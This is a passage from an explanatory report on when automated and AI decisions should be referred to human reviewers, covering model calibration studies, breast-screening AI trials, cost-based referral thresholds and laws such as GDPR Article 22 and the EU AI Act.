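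DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's new referral rate to infer how accurate it expected to be. Across 304 pairs of a model and a type of case, the models were overconfident in 201, or 66%. Their average expected accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's averages were close, at 80% expected and 78% actual, but its expected accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. This measure is indirect, since nobody asked the models for a probability, and some of the gaps may come from inconsistent referrals rather than mistaken confidence.

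The researchers next tried to correct the thresholds of two models. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral, which makes the best confidence threshold 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows the share of cases in which each model correctly chose whether to refer.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
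| Neither costs nor added reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Added reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model made better predictions but also referred fewer cases. Even with both changes, the model made the wrong choice about a fifth of the time.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and refer the case if the result was above 1. It then made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the training had left out. But it still needed the accuracy figure, because it couldn't estimate how likely it was to be right. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices fell to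 about 84%. Many of those choices were easy because the costs were so lopsided that the exact accuracy hardly mattered. When an error cost four times as much as a referral, only 48% to 68% were correct.

The practical lesson for a company is to measure accuracy on its own past cases and give the model the result. The study is less informative about how well the whole arrangement would work, because it covers only choices between two answers with known, fixed costs. It also counts the recorded human decision or behaviour as correct, so the person who receives a referral can never be wrong. The eight models are also weaker than the best now available.

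### Predicting errors with a second model

If a language model can't judge its own accuracy, a company can train a second model to do it. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried this in content moderation, where systems check text and videos for material such as hate or violence. Their second model used the probabilities the language model gave to each possible answer, the confidence it stated, and whether it reported that the evidence or the moderation policy was inconclusive. The second model learned from past cases which of these signs went with wrong answers.

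Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers the company would lose. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. With perfect reviewers, the formula gives a threshold of 36%, so a review is worthwhile only if the language model has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. They chose their threshold by testing different values, and the best was usually near 50%. This suggests that the second model's scores were not exact probabilities.

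GPT-4o-mini made about 900 text decisions. The cheapest simple method, which used a cut-off based on the language model's own probabilities, referred 331 of them at a reported cost of $132. The second model referred 148 at a reported cost of $38, while never referring anything cost $127. The second model also had the lowest cost for the other six language models tested on text. Its results on videos were uneven, and for three of the nine language models it saved nothing over the best simple method.

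The reported $38 understates the full cost because the researchers' formula subtracts the cost of every error that reviewers catch, as well as adding the cost of those they never see. The text test contained 150 errors. If they cost $127 in total, each error cost about 85 cents and each review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would have cost about $80.

The published accuracy scores imply that about 105 of the 148 referred decisions were wrong and 45 errors went unreviewed. Adding the cost of the reviews to the cost of those 45 errors, as in the insurer's example, gives roughly $120, only slightly better than never referring anything. The same calculation gives more than $200 for the simple method. The second model was therefore much better at choosing which cases to refer, but reviews were too expensive for referral to save much.

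Bachar and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made the language models more confident and worsened their calibration. This doesn't necessarily contradict DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose models mostly had to reason about an accuracy figure they were given.

### Unknown costs and losses outside the company

All these calculations need a figure for the cost of an error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that organisations usually don't have one. An insurer can easily find out what it pays its reviewers, but may have little idea what a wrongly refused claim costs in complaints, lawsuits and lost customers.

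The figure used for the cost of an error can change which claims people see. If it doubles from $200 to $400, the threshold rises from 90% to 95% with perfect reviewers, and from 85% to 90% with reviewers who are right 95% of the time. With the imperfect reviewers, the insurer should then start referring the 1,500 harder claims. Its daily cost would be $144,000 if it did and $156,000 if it referred only the 500 hardest.

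But the insurer can make this choice with only a rough estimate of what an error costs. With the same reviewers, reviewing one of the 1,500 harder claims raises accuracy by seven points, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than $20/0.07, or about $286. For the hardest claims, the break-even cost is about $74. Managers who can't say whether an error costs $400 or $900 can still be confident that they should refer both groups.

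Singh and colleagues calculated the most that an organisation should pay for a review. A review was worth up to 0.82 times the cost of a false alarm when a missed case cost 5 times as much as a false alarm, and up to 4.35 times when a missed case cost 50 times as much.

Losses that fall on other people are harder to deal with, because the formula doesn't determine whose losses should count. Bachar and colleagues counted the business that a company loses through moderation errors, but not the harm to somebody who sees a violent video and remains a customer. The insurer could make the same omission. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs the insurer only $50, because few customers complain, but costs the customer another $350. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, counting only the insurer's losses gives a threshold of 55%, and the insurer would refer no claims. Counting the customer's losses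 as well raises the threshold to 90%, and the insurer would refer 2,000 claims a day.

The insurer can at least work out the cost per error that its present threshold implies, by rearranging the formula to give c_e = c_r/(q − threshold). If its software came with a threshold of 70% and nobody changed it, the insurer is acting as though an error costs $20/0.25, or $80. Its managers, or a regulator, can then ask whether $80 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of wrongly refusing a family's claim for a flooded kitchen.

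## Referral rules based on stakes, risk scores and disagreement

A confidence threshold lets through every error a system makes with high confidence, so organisations can add rules that refer decisions to senior staff however confident the system is.

### Amounts, protected categories and irreversible actions

The simplest of these triggers is a dollar amount. If the insurer's system is 99% confident about paying a $50,000 fire claim, it pays without a review because its confidence exceeds the 90% threshold, which the insurer based on an average error cost of $200. But a wrong payment would lose $50,000, so the expected loss is $500, or 25 times the cost of a review. The cost formula would give this claim a threshold of 99.96%, and few systems can estimate confidence that precisely. The insurer can avoid the problem by referring every claim above $5,000 for review.

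However, if an ordinary reviewer decides 95% of large claims correctly and the system decides 99% correctly, referring the fire claim to that reviewer raises the expected loss from $500 to $2,500. Large claims may need a slower review or a more expert reviewer.

People who know the limit can also stay under it. A builder with a $9,000 repair could send two invoices for $4,500 each, and the system would treat them as two small claims. The insurer can make this harder by adding up claims for the same customer, address or event over 30 days, and by looking for an unusual number of claims just below $5,000.

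An organization can also refer every decision about a certain group of people, such as customers with a serious illness, or every decision of a certain kind, such as a refusal. The law fixes some of these categories. Such a rule can catch errors that don't show up in an average. Suppose that 100 of the 8,000 easy claims come from customers who used an interpreter, and the system gets 20 of them wrong. It gets 140 of the other 7,900 wrong, so it is right on 98% of easy claims overall, and its stated confidence of 98% looks well calibrated. None of the 100 claims triggers a review unless the insurer has a rule for that group. However, the rule misses customers whose files don't show that they belong to the group, and a very broad category fills the queue with routine cases.

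A trigger for irreversible actions covers decisions where a later check would come too late, such as sending money to a foreign account or scrapping a damaged car that an engineer might need to examine. Somebody has to list these actions in advance, which is hard because whether an action can be reversed may depend on when the reversal happens. A health insurer can reverse a refusal of treatment at any time, but after three months the reversal may be useless to the patient.

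### Unfamiliar cases and missing facts

A system can be very confident about a case unlike any it has learned from. Software can look for such cases by measuring how much a new case differs from the most similar past ones, or by checking whether it falls within the system's intended use. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, applied the second check to a Google system, using the records of 50,000 women from two screening centres in Britain's National Health Service. The system's exclusion rules removed 8.7% of the women, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images, and people would still have to read those scans.

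These checks miss a new kind of fraud if the claims look ordinary on paper. They can also trigger far too often after a harmless change, such as a redesigned claim form.

A missing fact can also make high confidence misleading. The insurer's policy excludes slow leaks. If a file doesn't show when a leak began, the system may still be 95% confident that the claim should be paid, because most leaks in past claims were sudden. The insurer could refer every water claim that lacks that date.

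Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, recommend that referral rules specify which missing fact triggers a referral. A rule that "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined. If the rule refers a complaint when the system can't tell whether the customer wants sympathy or a refund, the reviewer knows what to find out. If the answer is in a database, the system can look it up without a referral. Li and Zhao don't test the method, and it covers only facts that somebody thought to list. A clerk in a hurry can also defeat it by making up a missing date.

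### Risk scores in breast screening

The best measurements of such triggers come from breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Few of the women screened have cancer, so most second readings find nothing.

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI risk score to decide which scans needed a second reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scans scoring 8 or more they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas.

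| | Reading with AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

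A risk score is different from confidence in a decision. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first 80,000 women in the MASAI trial. Radiologists found cancer in 208 of the 2,875 scans that scored 10, or about 7%. A system that had to answer yes or no would, on average, answer "no cancer" for these scans with 93% confidence, so a rule that referred only decisions below 90% confidence would not refer them. MASAI's rule gave them two readers because missing a cancer is much worse than reading a scan unnecessarily.

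Low scores also indicated low risk, but they didn't rule out cancer. Among 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. They found another 30 among scans that scored 8 or 9. A radiologist still read all of these scans, so the trial supports giving low-risk cases one reviewer instead of two, but it didn't test giving them no reviewer.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help patients, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).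 The result ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, based partly on the counts of 82 and 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance and does not establish a reduction. The share of cancers that radiologists caught at screening did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of that rise came from the extra cancers found at screening rather than the smaller number found later.

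The trial also can't separate the effect of the referral rule from that of the other help the radiologists received. They may have found some of the extra cancers because of the marks on the images, or because they looked harder at scans with high scores.

### Disagreement between two assessors

An organisation can also refer a case when two assessors give different answers. The assessors may be two models, two people, or one of each. This rule catches an error that one assessor makes with high confidence, as long as the other doesn't make the same error.

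Suppose the insurer runs a second model on the 8,000 easy claims, and it gets 95% of them right. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 544 claims. Reviewing those claims costs $10,880 and, if the reviewers make no mistakes, catches 152 of the first system's 160 errors, worth $30,400. But models that learned from the same past claims are likely to share mistakes. If the second model repeats 128 of the 160 errors, the insurer reviews 304 claims for $6,080 and catches only 32 errors, worth $6,400.

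The German PRAIM study tested an alert triggered by disagreement between a radiologist and an AI system. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) call this a "safety net" in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A radiologist first read the scan without AI marks. If the radiologist judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to look again and accept or reject the alert.

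The software rated 3,959 of the 260,739 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them, or 0.9% of the group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Those diagnoses were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, though 61 were early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. The study ended too soon to show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had also marked cancers.

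PRAIM's comparison between groups is weaker evidence than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it for scans it had already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for this. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with AI.

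In PRAIM, the radiologist who had just called the scan normal could dismiss the alert without consulting anyone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter rule from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, where any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if the radiologists had not selected it.

A group can still dismiss a correct warning. In the British study, Warren and colleagues replaced the second human reader with AI, and pairs of readers settled the disputed cases. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that screening round. The readers often had some reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location the researchers knew.

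Disagreement can also create a lot of work. At the centre that referred only disagreements, the number of disputed cases rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which also referred cases that both readers wanted to recall, it rose by 22%. The AI still saved an estimated 40% of reading time overall, because it did half of the initial readings.

### Applying the screening results elsewhere

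MASAI's large increase in detected cancers may not be typical. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined earlier studies and found that AI triage detected about as many cancers as ordinary double reading (ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07).

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) separated studies by design. In three randomised or paired trials, cancer detection rose by an average of 13%, with an uncertainty range from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. In five non-randomised studies, it rose by an average of 22%, with a range from 8% to 37%. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that confounding, such as radiologists' choice of scans in PRAIM, would produce larger gains in the non-randomised studies. But MASAI's 29% is higher than both averages, so study design can't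 fully explain the differences. A screening programme that adopts MASAI's rule can reasonably expect to save reading time, but should not count on finding 29% more cancers.

Other organisations can copy these designs more safely than they can expect the same results. A bank could have a loan officer decide first and show the system's answer only if it differs, as PRAIM did. But if only one officer reads each file now, the bank could not expect MASAI's 44% cut in reading workload, because it has no second reading to drop.

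Screening programmes also learn about many of their mistakes eventually, because a missed cancer usually grows until someone finds it. The insurer, however, has to look for wrongly paid claims itself, because the customer has no reason to complain.

### Random samples of unreferred decisions

Random selection is the only trigger here that doesn't require anyone to predict where the errors will be. It catches few errors, but it lets the insurer estimate how many the other triggers miss.

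Suppose the insurer carefully checks a random sample of 200 of the day's 8,000 unreferred claims and finds four errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 5%, or about 45 to 400 errors a day across the 8,000 claims. There is less than a 2.5% chance that a sample of 200 would contain four or fewer errors if the true rate were above 5%, or four or more if it were below about 0.6%.

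That interval is too wide for most decisions, but the insurer can combine samples from several days. If ten such samples contain 40 errors in 2,000 claims, the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 2.7%. Even if a sample of 200 claims contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

The checks have to be more accurate than ordinary reviews. If reviewers are right 95% of the time and the true error rate is 2%, they will disagree with the system on about 14 of the 200 claims and be wrong on about 10 of those. The insurer would then estimate an error rate of 7%. A second handler should settle the disagreements. The first reviewer should decide without seeing the system's answer, to avoid automation bias.

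If a fault affects one claim in 2,000, a sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The insurer can check a larger share of large claims, as long as it allows for this when it estimates the overall rate. For example, it might find five errors in 100 of the 400 largest claims and one error in 100 of the other 7,600. That is six errors in 200 checks, or 3%, but the estimated rate for all 8,000 claims is 1.2%, based on 20 errors among the largest claims and 76 among the rest.

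### What a change in the referral rate means

A falling referral rate could mean that the system is improving or that the trigger has stopped working. Suppose a software update raises the system's stated confidence on the 1,500 harder claims from 88% to 95%, so the insurer no longer refers them. The table compares a real improvement in accuracy with a rise in stated confidence alone, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

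| | Before the update | Accuracy rises to 95% | Accuracy stays at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Override rate | 17% | 32% | 32% |
| Errors in unreferred claims | 160 | 235 | 340 |
| Error rate in unreferred claims | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Daily cost | $72,000 | $57,000 | $78,000 |

The referral and override rates are the same whether the system has improved or not, because both describe the 500 claims that still go to reviewers. The referral rate could also fall because customers sent in easier claims, split large claims into smaller ones, or guessed missing dates.

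In MASAI, the Swedish trial, version 1.7 of the screening software Transpara gave its top score to 7.2% of scans. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran the same version on 117,709 Norwegian scans, and 10.1% received the top score (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The women's ages and the X-ray machines differed between the two countries, so a hospital can't assume that a threshold will produce the same workload as elsewhere.

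Larsen and colleagues also ran version 2.1 on the Norwegian scans. The share of scans with the top score hardly changed, at 10.7%, so a manager who watched only the referral rate would have seen almost no difference. But those scans now included 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. They still included about 45% of interval cancers.

The share of cases flagged can also rise sharply without the system becoming worse at telling cases apart. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's system at two London screening services in 2023, in which the system did not affect patients' care. The researchers had set its thresholds using scans from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other,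 well above the target. It ranked scans by risk about as well as before, but its scores had shifted. After the researchers reset the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The rates also varied so much from week to week that a lasting change would have been hard to spot.

The insurer can investigate why referrals fell by temporarily running the old version of the software alongside the new one and sampling from the 1,500 claims that only the old version would have referred. In a sample of 200, it should find about 10 errors if the system has improved and about 24 if only the scores have risen, which is usually enough to tell the difference. A sample of 200 from all 9,500 unreferred claims would contain about five errors in the first case and seven in the second.

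## Decisions that the law assigns to people

So far the insurer has chosen which claims go to a person, but for some decisions the law sets the role a person must play. Some laws require a person to make the decision, or to review it if somebody asks. Others require only that a competent person oversees the system, or that an official of a certain rank approves it.

| What the law requires | Law | Who must comply | Status on 6 December 2026 |
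|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision, with exceptions | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data to decide about people | In force since 2018; changes proposed |
| A person makes the decision | EU Platform Work Directive | Companies that organise work through an app or website | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
| A health professional makes the decision | California Senate Bill 1120 | Health plans and health insurers | In force since January 2025 |
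| A person reviews the decision on request | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that use personal data to decide about people | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| People can opt out of automation or appeal to a person | California privacy regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Adopted; duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| A competent person oversees the system | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
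| A senior official approves the system | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | In force |

### Decisions that a person must make

Article 22 of the GDPR is the broadest of these rules. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists its three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must be based only on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The organisation that decides why and how to use the person's data is responsible for complying.

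An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. EU regulators treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects.

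In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations use the GDPR's contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and the member states are still negotiating, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked how the score worked, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A firm that sells fraud scores to insurers might therefore have its own duties under Article 22 if the insurers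 nearly always refuse claims with high scores. The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as a decision.

The Platform Work Directive covers fewer decisions but makes no exception for contracts or consent. If a company such as Uber wants to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or do something equally harmful to the worker, a person must make the decision. The company must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A directive binds governments, which must pass their own laws to implement it, so drivers' protection still depends partly on whether their country met the deadline four days ago.

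Under California's Senate Bill 1120, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can deny, delay or change a treatment on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer can still let AI approve treatments, and US health insurers already seem more willing to use AI for approvals than for refusals. The law leaves a gap because this requirement doesn't apply when an insurer refuses a treatment on the ground that the policy doesn't cover it.

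### Review on request

Britain has dropped the general prohibition, and organisations there can now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

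The UK GDPR's safeguards apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator (ICO) includes the denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant. If an organisation can't tell which people a decision will affect seriously, the ICO advises it to offer the safeguards to everyone.

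Reviewing claims only when customers ask would cost the insurer far less than having people decide every claim. Reviewing all 10,000 claims costs $200,000 a day. If 2% of customers asked for human intervention, the 200 reviews would cost $4,000. But the insurer would then find only the errors that customers complain about and would miss wrongly paid claims.

The safeguards also don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. As Huq points out, this excludes decisions that a person makes, even when AI materially influences them. A customer can demand a human review under this law if the system alone refused their claim, but not if a handler refused it on the system's advice. Public officials have a separate duty, known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case, to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know, but it doesn't bind private insurers.

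California's privacy regulations will work in a similar way. They will apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. The business will have to tell people in advance and let them opt out, though it will generally be able to refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

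### Overseers for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems and the organisations that use them. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance pricing. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and interrupt it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

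Neither article generally requires a person to decide each case, so one trained overseer could watch thousands of decisions and step in only occasionally. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

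These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 might avoid the duties for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already in use.

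The invented insurer's kitchen claims would probably fall outside these rules, because the Act's high-risk list covers the pricing of life and health policies but not claims for water damage.

### Approval by rank

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions in the federal government. Before using one, a department answers a long questionnaire about the system and the people it affects. The score puts the system at one of four levels, ranging from minor, easily reversed effects to very serious, irreversible ones.

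| Impact level | Human role in each decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The system can decide without direct human involvement | Neither of the two authorities below |
| III | A person makes the final decision | The deputy head, who is the department's top official |
| IV | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive thus uses one assessment to settle two decision rights, and it is the only law in this section that requires approval from higher ranks. The rank depends on the system's expected impact, not on the individual case, so a deputy head who approves a level III system may never see one of its decisions. The department also fills in its own questionnaire, and it can avoid the extra requirements of level III by scoring just below it.

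### What makes human involvement count

Most of these duties would achieve little if the person could simply sign off on the automated decision. Under EU guidelines from 2017, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the ICO's more detailed draft guidance, the reviewer needs discretion to alter the result, training in the system's logic and limitations, and the relevant data. The review must also take place before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it.

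A reviewer who gets a warning for overriding an automated decision doesn't really have the authority to do so. The Platform Work Directive protects the people who oversee a platform's systems from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which includes overriding automated decisions. The other laws contain no protection this explicit.

A reviewer needs both competence and information. Under the California privacy regulations, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Even an experienced claims handler would fail this test if they saw only a fraud score of 87, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

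Time is the easiest of these to check. The manager who signs 400 of the insurer's decisions a day has 72 seconds for each, a tenth of the time a proper reading takes. To read all 10,000 claims properly, the insurer would need 250 such people. No law in this section sets a minimum review time. The ICO recommends recording how the person was involved, and the insurer's record could include how long each file was open and what the reviewer looked at.

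The ICO also considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient, because they miss some decisions. If the insurer checks 500 random claims, the other 9,500 remain automated in law, though the insurer may still want the sample to estimate its error rate. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement in a decision either.

A referral can hide an automated decision. Suppose a bank's system flags possible fraud, freezes a customer's account and sends the case to a reviewer. Even if the reviewer has full authority to end the freeze, no person decided to start it. The ICO gives an automated freeze as an example of a decision that can be significant. A bank could reduce the problem by holding only the suspicious payment, or by having someone review the case before the freeze begins, though that gives a real fraudster more time.

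In a 2026 report on recruitment, the ICO found that employers who claimed to have human review often carried it out superficially or inconsistently, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Those employers may have been making automated decisions without telling applicants.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, tested these requirements in court in Amsterdam. In one case, Uber had permanently closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decision, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes. Uber replied that its risk team had reviewed each case, and a district court accepted this in 2021.

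The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found the reviews were only a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that Uber also gave no examples of drivers whom the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The decisions therefore counted as automated under Article 22, although people had taken part in them.

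Uber's problem was largely a lack of evidence. The court might well have decided differently if Uber's records had shown a trained reviewer reading the trip data, hearing the driver's explanation and sometimes keeping an account open. A driver accused of taking a fraudulent detour may know that the road was closed, and a reviewer who never asks has little information beyond what the software used.

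According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned a fraud probability score, an earning profile and the way Ola allocated rides. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms in all three of that day's judgments, two about Uber and one about Ola. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding what the drivers needed to understand the decisions. But winning an explanation did not give the drivers their accounts back, and the explanation was slow to arrive. In October 2023, a district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, Personnel Today reported.

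In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed some with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding against Uber to a complete absence of human intervention.

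Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that people reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, a later review wouldn't necessarily excuse the suspensions, because drivers lose income as soon as they are suspended.

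### Whether these duties make systems safer

Ben Green argues that laws of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials are free to depart from the system's advice, and others require meaningful human input. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them, because they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then legitimise faulty systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

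The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes two cases in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) where staff had formal authority over automated decisions but faced obstacles to using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

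The EDPS accepts much of Green's argument. It warns that adding a person doesn't by itself produce better decisions, and that organisations shouldn't use oversight to justify a defective system. But it concludes that oversight needs better conditions, and lists four: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real power to override, and intentions that fit the role. The last was missing in Robodebt, where staff had reason to care more about volume than accuracy. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the decision is automated and apply safeguards accordingly.

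In 2026 the EDPS followed this with a checklist. DLA Piper reports that it covers training, escalation procedures, decision logs, appeals, and whether operators have the authority to override or suspend the system. The checklist also suggests measuring how often reviewers detect errors.

These proposals deal with the Polish case better than with Green's main objection. Advisers with more time and their managers' support would probably have overridden the algorithm more often, but experiments on reviewers give reasons to doubt that the advisers would have overridden the right decisions. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system goes into use. None of the laws in this section expressly requires an organisation to show in advance that its reviewers catch errors.

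Green's claim about legitimacy is less convincing where courts examine what reviewers did. Having reviewers did not protect Uber in Amsterdam, because the court disregarded their work. But this scrutiny depends on somebody bringing a case. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later.

The regulators' advice also has limited force. The EDPS paper disclaims any legal interpretation, and the checklist is addressed to EU institutions. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The guidance will contribute to a statutory code that British courts must take into account in relevant cases, which would give the ICO's views on spot checks and timing considerably more weight.

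## Choosing the reviewer

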